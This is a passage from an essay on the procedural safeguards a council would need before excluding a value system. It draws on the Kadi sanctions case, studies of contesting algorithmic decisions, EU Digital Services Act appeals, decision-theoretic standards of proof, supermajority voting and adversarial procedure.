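or about two in three. With a temporary freeze, a later review can catch some of these mistakes. For a permanent exclusion, a reviewer should at least treat four failed reasons as grounds for doubting the fifth.

None of the allegations concerned what Kadi believed. A council would find it harder to be specific about a value system than about a hiring in 1992, but it can still say which text it means, how it interprets that text, and how many of the people who hold the value system act on that interpretation.

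The UN committee had already removed Kadi from its list when he won his case. It did so on 5 October 2012, after he applied through its Ombudsperson, a post created during the case, and the EU followed, as a notice from the Isle of Man Government shows. The United Nations' announcement, *Security Council Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Deletes Entry of Yasin Abdullah Ezzedine Qadi* (2012), gives no reason for the removal. Readers couldn't tell whether the committee now thought the allegations false or merely old, and other people on the list learned nothing they could use in their own cases. The duty to give reasons should therefore also apply when a council lifts an exclusion.

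### Late reasons, stock phrases and secrets

The Kadi case supports the sceptical view that officials decide first and find their reasons afterwards. The UN committee released its summary of reasons seven years after it listed Kadi and seven weeks after the defeat in court. The Commission answered Kadi's comments on 8 December, ten days after it had relisted him, and the General Court found that the Commission had never considered questioning the UN's view.

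Yet the late reasons still failed. A reviewer doesn't need to know what moved the council, because the reviewer can test an invented reason against the same evidence as a sincere one. A council that acts out of greed and later finds a true ground is a harder case. Schauer's mechanism helps there, since anyone can ask whether the council applies that ground to its friends. The council should also publish its reasons before it votes, and give fresh notice if it wants to add one later. The Court allowed late reasons for a first listing only because the freeze depends on surprise. If the holders of a value system might hide weapons or resources, the council could impose a short freeze while it writes its reasons.

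Published reasons are more likely to fail because they are stock phrases than because they are invented. When the Commission relisted Kadi, it wrote that it had "carefully considered" his comments and found the listing justified by his association with al-Qaeda. It could have written the same about anyone on the list. The Court of Justice of the European Union requires "individual, specific and concrete reasons". A simple check is to put another name into the statement and see whether it reads just as well. This is consistent with Schauer's point that reasons are general, because the criterion should fit many cases even though the facts should fit only one. However, the Court did not require a detailed response to the person's comments, so the reply can still consist of stock phrases. A council that wants to exclude someone permanently should have to answer each objection.

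Some evidence must stay secret, for instance because publishing it would expose an informant. The Court lets an authority keep such evidence from the listed person but not from the judges, who decide whether the secrecy is necessary. If it isn't and the authority still refuses to disclose the evidence, the judges ignore it. If secrecy is necessary, they look for a compromise, such as giving the person a summary, and consider whether the evidence deserves less weight because he couldn't answer it. Some countries also let a special advocate, a lawyer who may see the secret material, argue for him.

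Most evidence about a value system is public, since it consists of texts, programmes and past conduct. The main exception is evidence of a planned threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that learning about threats can make them more likely, so a council could withhold the method and still publish who made the threat, when, and what they demanded. If even those details are too dangerous to publish, the council can guard against that threat without excluding anyone.

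## Whether published reasons can be contested

A council can publish detailed reasons for excluding people and still leave them no way to show that those reasons are wrong. Researchers who study automated decisions know this problem well. A bank may tell an applicant that its software refused her a loan because she has too much debt. She may understand this reason but can't check which debts the software counted or how it treated other applicants with the same debts.

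Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to contest decisions that software makes about them without human involvement. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban found this right "barely articulated" in the law. Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues wrote about contestability in algorithmic systems in 2019. In 2023 Kars Alfrink and colleagues defined contestability broadly, as protection against fallible, unaccountable, illegitimate and unjust decisions by guaranteeing that a human can step in.

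### Four uses of a reason

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, find that definition too broad, because information that serves one purpose may be useless for another. For the sect that planned to engineer devout descendants, an explanation would describe how the council reached its verdict, for instance that a clerk compared the sect's catechism with the criteria and found a match in chapter four. A justification would give the reasons why it is right to exclude anybody on that ground. For recourse, the sect would need to know what to change to get a better verdict next time, such as dropping the engineering plan. To contest the verdict, the sect would have to show that the verdict was wrong when the council gave it, perhaps because the branch that wrote chapter four had left the sect years before.

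Huang and Grote distinguish justification from contestation. Justification concerns a decision system as a whole, and whoever runs the system has to provide it. They treat Binns's demand for public reason as a demand for justification. Contestation concerns a single decision, and the affected person has to find the error. An exclusion shouldn't follow that division, since the judges in Kadi's case made the authority prove its reasons. But even if the council bears the burden of proof, the sect needs material it can use to respond.

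Recourse is a poor substitute for contestation. A sect can often get a better verdict only by giving up part of what it values, whereas an applicant can pay off a debt without changing what she values. Recourse also assumes that the first verdict was right, so the council would tell a sect it had misread to renounce something the sect never believed.

### What happened in 168 challenges

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, looked for what successful challenges to algorithmic decisions have in common. He searched two legal databases, the enforcement records of US regulators, and cases that scholars, journalists and campaign groups had collected. He kept cases in which an algorithm had played a material part in a decision against someone, and that person or a representative had challenged it through a formal channel. The resulting 168 cases date from 2012 to 2025, are mostly American,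 and concern jobs, housing, credit, healthcare, policing, welfare benefits and online platforms.

He then recorded how much evidence the challengers obtained. Full access meant the inputs, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases. Partial access meant outputs or overall patterns. He counted a challenge as successful if it ended in a favourable judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000. Of the 120 cases that had ended:

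| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

The quality of the explanation made almost no difference. Challengers with evidence won more than nine times in ten whether the organisation had explained its decision well, badly or not at all. Four challengers received detailed explanations but no evidence, and all four lost.

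Two of the cases show how access to evidence can affect a challenge. Eric Loomis challenged a Wisconsin prison sentence that relied partly on a risk score from a program called COMPAS. He couldn't find out how the program weighted its inputs or compare his score with those of similar defendants, and in 2016 the state's supreme court upheld the use of the score. The US agency that enforces employment discrimination law had more success against iTutorGroup, a tutoring company. The agency could examine results across many applicants, which showed that the hiring software rejected people over 55, and the company settled for $365,000.

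Stewart describes two gates that a challenger must pass. The procedural gate is getting hold of evidence, and the doctrinal gate is having a complaint the law recognises. All six challenges that failed despite full access to evidence were suits against online platforms, and he attributes the failures to Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. A council that dismisses a doctrine's holders as unreasonable also closes the doctrinal gate, because they could prove every fact and still lose.

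He says a challenge can fail in five ways. People may get no reason, or one they can't check, as Kadi did with the unnamed Albanian firms. They may have evidence but no body to hear them, or a body with no standards to decide by. Or they may win, but nobody corrects the decision.

The success rates are less reliable than the list of failures. A rate above 90% suggests that lawyers brought mainly cases they expected to win, as Stewart himself says. Judges may also be more likely to order disclosure in strong cases. Stewart's coding strengthens this link between strong cases and access to evidence. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim and no access if they couldn't, so he was likely to count a vague case as one without access. He did all the coding himself, and some entries are audits or internal reviews instead of lawsuits.

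The summary also gives 28 cases without access, while the appendix lists 38, of which 14 had ended and one had succeeded. Of the 13 losses, three were drivers' claims that ran into arbitration clauses, and two were complaints on which a regulator took no action. Under Stewart's own scheme, those five lacked a forum at least as much as evidence. The platform cases are doubtful too, because the US Supreme Court decided one of them, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, under an anti-terrorism law without ruling on Section 230.

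Stewart claims to have found a pattern, not a cause. The pattern is still some evidence, though from only four cases, that a good explanation does little to help people who can't check it.

### Evidence that should change a verdict

Suppose the sect does get access. It still has to know what to look for, and Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, set out what would oblige a decision-maker to reverse a decision by its own principles. They treat the decision as a bet on something that nobody can observe yet, such as whether a borrower will repay. Let p(x) be the probability of this, given the facts x about the person. The lender approves the loan if

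p(x) > τ

where τ is a threshold that the lender has chosen. For an exclusion, p(x) could be the probability that a movement would torment others, and τ would be the standard of proof.

In practice, the decision-maker has only a record of x and an estimate of p, so the decision can go wrong in several ways. The record may be false, as when the council attributes a text to the wrong branch of a movement. It may also omit something decisive. A student accused of cheating can produce her early drafts, and a movement can produce a ruling by its elders that forbids acting on the violent passage.

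The estimate can also be arbitrary. Developers can usually train many models that perform equally well overall but disagree about a particular person. If the lender has no good reason to prefer its own model, the chance that the model is wrong about her is at least

min(share of models that approve, share of models that refuse)

The same reasoning applies to people who interpret doctrines. Suppose ten equally qualified scholars read a movement's scripture, and seven conclude that it commands harm while three conclude that it doesn't. At least three of them must be wrong, so a council that picks one scholar at random runs at least a 30% risk of error. Even unanimity wouldn't eliminate the risk, because all ten may share a prejudice. Real councils also choose their scholars less impartially than a random draw would.

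Freiesleben and colleagues assume that both sides want the decision to be correct, and they leave open what happens when the two are adversaries. Huang and Grote assume the two are adversaries and examine counterfactual explanations, which are statements like "you would have got the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher". Many such statements are true of any decision, so an institution can choose one that doesn't expose it to a challenge. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. It might have been true that he would have been hired if he had a doctorate, but he could build a case only if he learned that a different test result would have got him hired.

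The institution also cannot easily provide every counterfactual that might matter. An applicant might still have been rejected if she had been white, or if she had been a man, but hired if she had been a white man. With ten suspect characteristics, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations to check. Huang and Grote would let people ask the system a limited number of questions themselves. A case worker would suggest which questions to ask, since Behm might not have guessed that the personality test was the problem. Huang and Grote admit that this costs money and may expose private data or trade secrets.

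They also distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn the decision, and they require only the first for a decision to count as contestable. That seems right for the holders of a value system too, since they can hardly prove their whole case before anyone reviews it.

### Appeals by the million

The largest working system of reasons and appeals covers online platforms in the EU. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must send the user a specific statement of reasons, including the facts and the rule it relied on. It must also run an internal complaints system (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026). A user who is still unhappy can go to a certified outside body. National authorities enforce the Act against most platforms. The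 European Commission supervises the largest, which at least a tenth of the EU's population visit each month (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

In the first two years of the Act's full application, users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves, which reversed about 50 million (30%) of them, according to EFE's *Ley de UE permitió que se revocasen 50 millones de bloqueos* (2026). In the first half of 2025, the outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and decided against the platform in 52% of the cases they closed.

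Those percentages aren't error rates for moderation as a whole, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a case, and platforms may give way to avoid trouble. Still, even with a duty to give reasons, platforms made tens of millions of decisions that they reversed after complaints. A council would decide far fewer cases and could take more care over each. But once others had divided a settlement, a council couldn't restore a share in it the next day, as a platform can with a deleted post.

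Outside review has grown quickly. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its chief executive (Hughes, 2026, *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*). Its decisions don't bind the platforms, which only have to engage with it in good faith. Hughes thinks the decisions matter anyway, because they reveal recurring mistakes and push platforms to reconsider. He has an interest in saying so, and a reviewer's advice would be little comfort to someone facing permanent exclusion if the council could ignore it.

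Eleven bodies now offer out-of-court dispute settlement free to users, and the platform pays the fee whichever side wins. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*, argue that these fees reward the bodies for the number of cases they handle, not the quality of their decisions. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* summarises an outside study, prepared for the Commission, that lists fees among five problem areas. The others are which decisions qualify for review, how platforms and bodies exchange information about a case, whether platforms tell users that the bodies exist, and what happens after a ruling. Most of Stewart's failures could recur in this system, even though Europe designed it for appeals.

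Even awkward forms can discourage people. On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made binding a set of promises by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta has four months to carry them out, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Brussels Times reports that users will reach the tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks, instead of the 11 to 20 they used to need.

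Platforms also write most of the rules they enforce. EFE reports that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 rested on a platform's own terms rather than on the law. Meta's rules on dangerous organisations and individuals come closest to excluding a value system, because they ban support for hateful ideologies such as Nazism and white supremacy, as well as for the groups and people on an internal list. In January 2021 the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation, ruled on a post containing a quotation attributed to Joseph Goebbels, which the user had meant as a criticism of Donald Trump's presidency. The Board restored the post and asked the company to explain what it meant by "praise" and "support", and to publish the list or at least give examples. The list was still secret that October, when the news site The Intercept published a leaked copy. A user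 who can't see the list can't argue that a group doesn't belong on it or ask why a similar group is missing.

### Testing a verdict with changed inputs

Stewart proposes a right to do that kind of comparison directly. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the affected person could submit up to 50 altered versions of her file and see how the result changes. In his example, Maria, who is 58, scores 0.42 in a hiring program that requires 0.60. When she changes only her graduation year, from 1991 to 2011, she scores 0.71. The higher score doesn't get her the job, but the employer now has to justify the difference, and she can take the result to an independent adjudicator.

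The holders of a value system could test a council in a similar way, by applying the council's stated ground for exclusion to a doctrine the council accepts. Suppose the council excludes a movement whose adult members alter their own brains so that they can never want to leave. The council's stated ground is that no value system may let people bind themselves for life. The movement's advocate points out that the council has admitted an order of monks who take lifelong vows. The council can reply that a monk who changes his mind can walk out. That is a fair answer, but it replaces the published ground with a narrower one about being able to leave.

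The advocate can then change the movement's file to make the brain alteration reversible. If the council still wouldn't admit the movement, the inability to leave wasn't the real reason either. The advocate could also change only the god's name or the founder's birthplace, much as Maria could change her surname.

A council is harder to test than a computer program because its members know which file is real and can give consistent answers to avoid embarrassment. Stewart similarly worries that companies might make their software behave better during tests, as in emissions fraud. The council could rule on the comparison cases before it learns which movement faces exclusion, or separate panels could judge different versions of the file. Neither method would work well for a famous movement, because members would recognise it under any name.

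The parties may also disagree about which doctrines are similar. Stewart accepts that this happens even with job applications. Whether "25 years' experience" means the same as "extensive experience" depends on whether the job calls for precision, which the parties may also dispute. He would have regulators decide in advance, after public comment, which changes should never matter. Rivals could do some of this when they first negotiate a settlement, before anyone knows whom the rule will protect. They might agree that names, places and founders are irrelevant, but they would probably have to leave the case of the monks to an adjudicator.

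Even a clear mismatch between two verdicts may be justified. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that a lender may rightly treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, even if they are otherwise alike. If no such difference justifies the two verdicts, at least one of them is wrong, but the comparison can't show which. The council could make its verdicts consistent by readmitting the movement or by excluding the monks. A mismatch should therefore trigger a review without deciding its outcome, and the monks should be told of the review and have the right to speak at it.

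## How much proof to require

A council that excludes people has to justify how much proof it requires, unlike a lender, which can set the minimum chance of repayment wherever suits its business. In decision theory, the threshold follows from how bad it would be to err in each direction.

Let p be the probability that a value system is intolerable, L_E the loss from wrongful exclusion and L_A the loss from wrongful admission. If the council excludes, its expected loss is (1 − p) × L_E. If it admits, its expected loss is p × L_A. Exclusion is therefore the better choice only when

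p > L_E / (L_E + L_A)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the losses. John Kaplan, an American legal scholar, applied this reasoning to criminal trials in the late 1960s. The English jurist William Blackstone had written that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and a ratio of 10 to 1 gives a threshold of 91%. Schauer and Zeckhauser (1996), in *On the Degree of Confidence for Adverse Decisions*, list ratios from other English writers of 5 to 1, 20 to 1 and 99 to 1, which give thresholds of 83%, 95% and 99%.

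Each loss has to be a difference between two outcomes. L_E is how much worse things go if the council excludes a tolerable value system than if it admits it. Jellema (2025) explains in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* that comparing only the two mistakes can give a different threshold. One proposal he discusses keeps Blackstone's ratio by scoring a false conviction at −10 and a false acquittal at −1, but it also scores a correct conviction at +1 and a correct acquittal at 0. The losses are then 10 and 2, and the threshold falls from about 91% to 83%. Correct outcomes matter for exclusion too, because even a justified exclusion hurts holders who would never have harmed anyone. That harm reduces L_A, the loss from admitting an intolerable system, and so raises the threshold.

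### Three thresholds

Suppose the council judges a wrongful permanent exclusion to be 20 times as bad as a wrongful admission, because the value system's holders would lose everything for good, whereas the other parties could still restrain an admitted movement that turned out to be dangerous. The threshold for permanent exclusion is then 20/21, or about 95%.

Wrongly excluding a value system does less harm if a trustee keeps its holders' share and a later review can give it back. Jellema makes the same point about preventive detention, where regular review gives the authorities a chance to correct a mistake fairly soon. If wrongful exclusion is then three times as bad as wrongful inclusion, the threshold for excluding a value system is a 75% probability that it should be excluded.

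The ratio can also reverse. If a movement might use its share to build a weapon that nobody could stop, the council might put the losses at 1 to 4, which would make the threshold 20%. It would then exclude some movements that are probably harmless.

Schauer and Zeckhauser defend even lower thresholds than this in ordinary life. They think a school with several applicants for a teaching job can reject one who has a 6% chance of being a sexual harasser, if it can do so privately and without giving reasons. They would require a higher probability when a decision is public, brands the person or takes away something he already has. An exclusion with published reasons is likely to do all three. The 1-to-4 ratio also assumes that nothing milder would prevent the catastrophe. If the other parties could keep the dangerous materials from the movement, L_A would shrink to the harm the movement could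 do without them.

How many mistakes of each kind the council makes depends on which of these thresholds it uses, how many of the accused value systems are tolerable, and how well it reads the evidence. A 95% threshold therefore doesn't guarantee twenty wrongful admissions for every wrongful exclusion.

### Waiting for more evidence

The formula assumes that the council must make a permanent choice now. Often the council could instead admit a movement provisionally and reconsider later. Schauer and Zeckhauser point out that an employer who keeps a worker can still dismiss him next year, while dismissing him usually rules out rehiring him.

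Imagine that a year of provisional admission would settle whether the movement is intolerable. It would cost a tolerable movement nothing, but an intolerable one would do harm h in the meantime. Waiting has an expected loss of p × h, so immediate exclusion is better only when

p > L_E / (L_E + h)

In the catastrophe case, L_E is 1 and L_A is 4. If an intolerable movement has a one in ten chance of causing the catastrophe within the year, h is 0.4 and the threshold rises from 20% to 71%. If it would cause the catastrophe at once, h is 4 and the threshold returns to 20%. A real year of observation would leave some doubt, especially if the movement knows when the year ends and behaves until then, so the right threshold is somewhere between 20% and 71%. Temporary restrictions would reduce h and raise the threshold.

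Admitting a movement is sometimes irreversible, because the movement would entrench itself. In that case, the council keeps its options open by excluding the movement temporarily, provided that the council can actually admit it later.

### Disputed losses

The most serious objection to the formula is that people disagree about the losses. Jellema describes a survey by Scurich and John, who asked former mental patients and psychiatrists about the use of restraints in hospitals. The median former patient thought that one needless restraint was as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it. The median psychiatrist thought that one such failure was as bad as seven needless restraints. The formula turns those answers into thresholds of 99.3% and 12.5%, so the two groups could disagree about whether to restrain a patient even if they agreed on every fact about him.

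Rivals over the long-term future may disagree even more than that. A council that holds the "humanity forever" view may believe that a future run by successors would contain nothing of value. It would then see almost no loss in wrongly excluding their supporters, so L_E and the threshold would both be close to zero. This means that the less a council values what its rivals want, the less evidence it would need to exclude them. The losses should therefore have to pass the same test as the grounds, and a council shouldn't be able to count a rival's goods as worthless on the basis of its own doctrine.

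Jellema would adjust the losses and the threshold in turn until both seem reasonable. For an imaginary scheme that detains repeat violent offenders for up to two years, he first assumes that failing to detain a dangerous person is ten times as bad as detaining a harmless one. This gives a threshold of about 10%, which he finds far too low. He then decides that needless detention is 70% as bad as missing a dangerous person, and gets about 50%. The method's merit is that critics can see which assumptions to attack. But a council that already knows whom it wants to exclude could adjust the losses in the same way until its evidence met the threshold. The parties would do better to agree on the ratio of the losses when they negotiate the settlement.

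If the council lowers the standard of proof for a movement because its violent record makes future harm likely, it counts the same evidence twice, since the record has already raised p. Laudan (2018), in *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, argues for a lower standard for serial offenders, because acquitting a guilty one does more harm than acquitting a guilty first offender. This argument makes some sense in a criminal trial, where the question is what the defendant did, but it transfers badly to the council's decision, which already rests on a prediction of future harm.

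Louis Kaplow argues in *Burden of Proof* that whoever sets a burden of proof should also consider its effects on behaviour, such as deterrence. For example, if a council can exclude a movement based on a few candid passages, other movements will stop publishing such passages, and later councils will have less evidence.

### The standards that legal bodies use

Legal bodies usually state their standards in words. These five run roughly from the weakest to the strictest:

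| Standard | Wording | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable belief | "reasonable grounds for believing" | British bans on terrorist organisations |
| Reasonable and credible information | "sufficient information to provide a reasonable and credible basis for the listing" | UN Ombudsperson's review of terrorist listings |
| Solid factual basis | "a sufficiently solid factual basis" | EU courts reviewing sanctions |
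| Clear and convincing evidence | "clear and convincing evidence" | American civil commitment of the mentally ill |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | "beyond a reasonable doubt" | Criminal convictions |

The British wording, "reasonable grounds" for a belief, comes from a tribunal's ruling on an Iranian opposition group, *Lord Alton of Liverpool and Others v Secretary of State* (2007). A minister can meet this standard and still be wrong, since two ministers who have seen different evidence can have reasonable grounds for opposite beliefs.

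In the United Nations talk *From adjudicating international crimes to reviewing delisting requests by individuals and entities* (2016), Catherine Marchi-Uhel, then the UN Ombudsperson, explained that her office's standard of proof is lower than the criminal standard because the Security Council describes its sanctions as preventive. The standard must still be demanding enough to support serious restrictions. The information must also support the listing at the time of the review, even if the listing was justified years earlier.

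The EU wording comes from the final Kadi judgment, as published by BAILII, a free database of case law. The EU test seems stricter than the UN's because judges have to check the allegations against evidence. Neither body has expressed its test as a percentage, and the order of the first three standards is open to argument.

Schauer and Zeckhauser put the American standards of proof at roughly 51% for most civil lawsuits, 75% for clear and convincing evidence and 95% for proof beyond reasonable doubt. On those figures, a permanent exclusion at 20 to 1 needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a reversible one at 3 to 1 needs clear and convincing evidence. A council shouldn't adopt the standards of proof used for sanctions just because sanctions seem the closest precedent, since asset freezes are supposed to be temporary.

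The council should also publish a numerical standard of proof alongside the verbal one. In an experiment that Jellema cites, the instructions "very likely" and "extremely likely" led to essentially the same verdicts.

### Who has to prove the case

A standard of proof sets how much evidence is enough, while the burden of proof determines who loses when there isn't enough. People often confuse the two when they speak of a presumption of innocence. Schauer and Zeckhauser point out that this presumption is compatible with any standard, since it puts the burden on the accuser without setting how much evidence the accuser needs.

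As in Kadi's case, the burden of proof should lie on the accuser, who here is whoever proposes the exclusion. This matters most when the threshold is low. Suppose a council believes that one in four unfamiliar movements is dangerous. If it only required a 20% probability of danger, it could exclude every unfamiliar movement without evidence about any of them.

An example from Schauer and Zeckhauser shows the problem with this. A school knows only that an applicant is called Ralph Bizzle, that a teacher of that name was once convicted of child molestation, and that the country has 17 teachers called Ralph Bizzle. The probability that the applicant is the molester is again about 6%, but they would hesitate to reject him because nothing else about him is even slightly suspicious. A council should likewise have to produce evidence about the specific movement before it counts general suspicion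 of unfamiliar movements against it.

### What evidence can settle

Calling a value system "intolerable" combines factual claims with a moral judgment. If a council says that a movement directs its members to torment others, evidence can show what the movement teaches, what its followers are likely to do, and whether milder limits could contain the harm.

The prediction about holders is the hardest of these to prove. Inner Temple Library's *Lord Alton of Liverpool and others v Secretary of State* (2008) summarises an appeal ruling on the same Iranian group. The court held that an organisation isn't "concerned in terrorism" just because its leaders might return to violence, if it has no capacity for terrorism and is doing nothing to acquire that capacity or encourage terrorism. A scripture's command to punish the godless once believers rule is similarly conditional. But a movement's present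 weakness is less reassuring to a council, because a share of the settlement might give the movement the capacity it lacks.

A prediction also needs a time limit. A movement with a 0.1% chance of committing an atrocity in any given year has a 63% chance of committing at least one in a thousand years, if the yearly chance stays the same. Over a long enough future, almost any value system would cross the threshold. Jellema reports that Christopher Slobogin, who writes on preventive detention, wants lawmakers to specify the kind of harm and the time period. A council should do the same, then compare its estimated probability with the same figure for the value systems it has admitted.

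Several claims are less likely to all be true than any one of them is. If the claims about doctrine, behaviour and containment each have an independent 75% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 42%. To be 95% sure of the whole case, the council would need to be about 98% sure of each claim. American criminal law guards against this problem by applying the reasonable doubt standard both to guilt overall and to every element of the offence, as Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) note.

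A high standard of proof can also hide a low threshold for risk. Some American laws have let a court commit a person if it finds beyond reasonable doubt that he is "likely" to do substantial harm. Slobogin suspects a "sleight of hand", because "beyond reasonable doubt" describes the court's confidence in its estimate, while the risk itself may be modest. Similarly, a council could prove beyond reasonable doubt that a text commands violence, though perhaps only one reader in fifty obeys it. The council should publish both its confidence that the text commands violence and its estimate of how many readers obey.

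### The moral verdict

Once the council has established the facts, it still has to decide whether a value system with those features is intolerable. Schauer and Zeckhauser similarly distinguish whether a charge is true from whether it matters if true. They say people arguing over reports about Bill Clinton's sex life during the 1992 American presidential campaign constantly confused the two questions.

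British law on control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects without a criminal conviction, separated the question of fact from the question of judgement. A ruling quoted in The National Archives' *AM v Secretary of State for the Home Department* calls the existence of reasonable grounds for suspicion "an objective question of fact". Another judgment in the National Archives shows that the minister also had to consider that the order was necessary, which takes judgement as well as evidence. A council could separate the questions too, by giving a probability for each factual claim and voting separately on whether those facts make the value system intolerable. The p in the formula would then be the probability that the facts are as alleged.

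Members could also put a probability on the moral verdict and multiply it by the probability that the facts are right. If they were 90% sure of the facts and 90% sure that those facts would make the value system intolerable, they would be 81% sure overall. But they have no agreed way to check the moral figure, and no later event will show whether their confidence was justified. Yudkowsky's Americans of 1800 would presumably have put a very high probability on interracial marriage being wrong.

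### Requiring more votes

Where proof isn't available, requiring a supermajority offers some protection because it stops a few members from imposing an unusual moral view on everyone else. It can't show that the verdict is right.

Take eight judges who vote independently, each with a 30% chance of being wrong. ("Wrong" might mean different from what they would conclude after long reflection.) The chance of each mistake depends on how many votes an exclusion needs:

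| Votes needed to exclude | Wrongful exclusion | Wrongful admission |
|---|---|---|
| Five of eight | 5.8% | 19% |
| Six of eight | 1.1% | 45% |

Requiring a sixth vote prevents about four-fifths of the wrongful exclusions but more than doubles wrongful admissions. Whether this is worth it depends on the same losses as before. If a value system is equally likely to be tolerable or intolerable before the vote, it is 84% likely to be intolerable after exactly five votes to exclude and 97% likely after exactly six. Five votes are therefore enough to meet the 75% threshold, but the 95% threshold requires six.

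Shared bias undoes most of the gain. Suppose that in half of all cases a common upbringing leads all eight judges to the same answer, which is wrong 30% of the time. Each judge is as reliable as before, but a five-vote rule now produces wrongful exclusions 18% of the time, and a six-vote rule 16%. Even requiring unanimity would only lower the figure to 15%, because in those cases a shared prejudice makes all eight judges vote the same way.

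The shared upbringing also makes a unanimous vote weaker evidence than a split one. If the judges were fully independent, eight votes to exclude would make the value system more than 99.8% likely to be intolerable. With the shared upbringing, the same vote makes it only 72% likely, which is below even the threshold for a reversible exclusion. A six-to-two vote to exclude still makes it 97% likely, because in this example the judges can disagree only when they have thought for themselves.

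Real bias doesn't follow a simple pattern, and nobody can measure how often it decides a vote. The parties can still reduce it by choosing judges from traditions that disagree with one another and by having each judge write down a verdict before hearing the others. Adding more judges with the same upbringing would reduce it very little.

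## What an opponent adds to a decision

Judges who share an upbringing may all overlook the same fact, and a higher standard of proof won't help them notice it. An opponent might notice it, because he has a reason to look for what they left out. Lawyers have long believed that a contest between two sides brings out the truth. Economists have worked out when it should, and psychologists have tested parts of the idea on students and managers.

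### Evidence from interested parties

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies a decision-maker who depends on people with a stake in the result. These people can leave things out, but the decision-maker can verify whatever they disclose. Suppose a council gives a judge three chapters of a movement's rulebook. If she knows that the book has four chapters and that the council wants the movement excluded, she can assume that the missing chapter helps the movement. The council then gains nothing by leaving it out, and she doesn't need an opponent. If she doesn't know that the fourth chapter exists, she needs an opponent who knows about it and will tell her.

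Competition doesn't always help a judge who is poorly informed or takes what she hears at face value, but Milgrom and Roberts find that it can make up for these weaknesses if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition for full disclosure as a requirement that somebody wants the truth known, whatever it is.

That condition can fail even when the two sides are enemies. Suppose a third of a movement's members reject its violent teaching. The council wants to exclude everyone, so it doesn't mention these moderates. The movement's leaders don't mention them either, because they would rather have everyone excluded than only the moderates admitted. The judge would learn about the split only if the moderates could speak for themselves.

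The model also needs claims that the judge can check. She can compare a quotation with the book it came from, but neither side can show her what believers privately intend.

### The burden of proof again

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares a judge who investigates for herself with one who listens to two opposed parties. He finds that listening to the parties is strictly better, even if the investigating judge is on average as well informed as they are. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, which lets the judge learn something even when neither side proves its case.

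Suppose, as a simplified example, that a movement is equally likely to be tolerable or intolerable. An investigating judge finds conclusive proof 60% of the time and otherwise has to guess, so she is wrong in 20% of cases. Now suppose the two sides bring the proof, which they can withhold but can't forge. The council can prove a true charge 90% of the time, while a tolerable movement can clear itself only 30% of the time, so proof is still available in 60% of cases overall.

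If neither side produces proof, the judge should admit the movement, because the council would probably have found something if the charge were true. She is then wrong only when the movement is intolerable and the council has no proof, which happens in

0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of cases.

If both sides had a 60% chance of proving a true case, this advantage would disappear and she would again be wrong 20% of the time.

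The burden should therefore fall on whichever side could more easily prove its case if it were right, which isn't always the side that knows more. A movement knows its own plans best, but it can hardly prove that it has no secret plan to threaten anyone. It can easily produce its official reading of a violent passage, so its silence about the passage is stronger evidence against it. Even if the percentages above were reversed, silence from both sides would make the movement only 87.5% likely to be intolerable. That would be enough for a reversible exclusion at the 75% threshold, but not for a permanent one at 95%.

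### Paying someone to look

Evidence also takes work to find. In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole ask why anyone would hire two partisans when one neutral investigator could research both sides. Their answer depends on the assumption that the employer can't observe how hard anyone searched and can tie pay only to the final decision.

Suppose the default is to admit a movement with restrictions. Evidence against the movement would lead to exclusion, and evidence in its favour would lift the restrictions. If both turn up, they cancel out and the default stands. A search for either kind of evidence has a 50% chance of success. A single investigator gets a bonus if her findings change the default. If she searches for only one kind, she has a 50% chance of earning the bonus. If she searches for both, her chance is still 50%, because she earns it only when exactly one search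 succeeds. The second search takes effort and doesn't raise her expected pay, so no bonus of this kind will persuade her to do it.

With two advocates, each earns a bonus only if the decision moves his way. The movement's advocate has a 25% chance of earning it if he searches and none if he doesn't, so he will search if the bonus is worth more than four times the cost of the search. He will still hide anything that hurts his side, and the judge has to rely on the other advocate to find it.

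An opponent paid a flat salary may have little reason to work hard, and one whose reappointment depends on the council may have a reason not to. Professional pride or sympathy for the movement could partly make up for this, though Dewatripont and Tirole's argument doesn't rely on either.

*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) is less favourable to contests and finds that neither adversarial judging nor neutral investigation is always better. In its model, an adversarial judge relies on each party's most favourable piece of evidence, while an idealised neutral investigator averages a sample.

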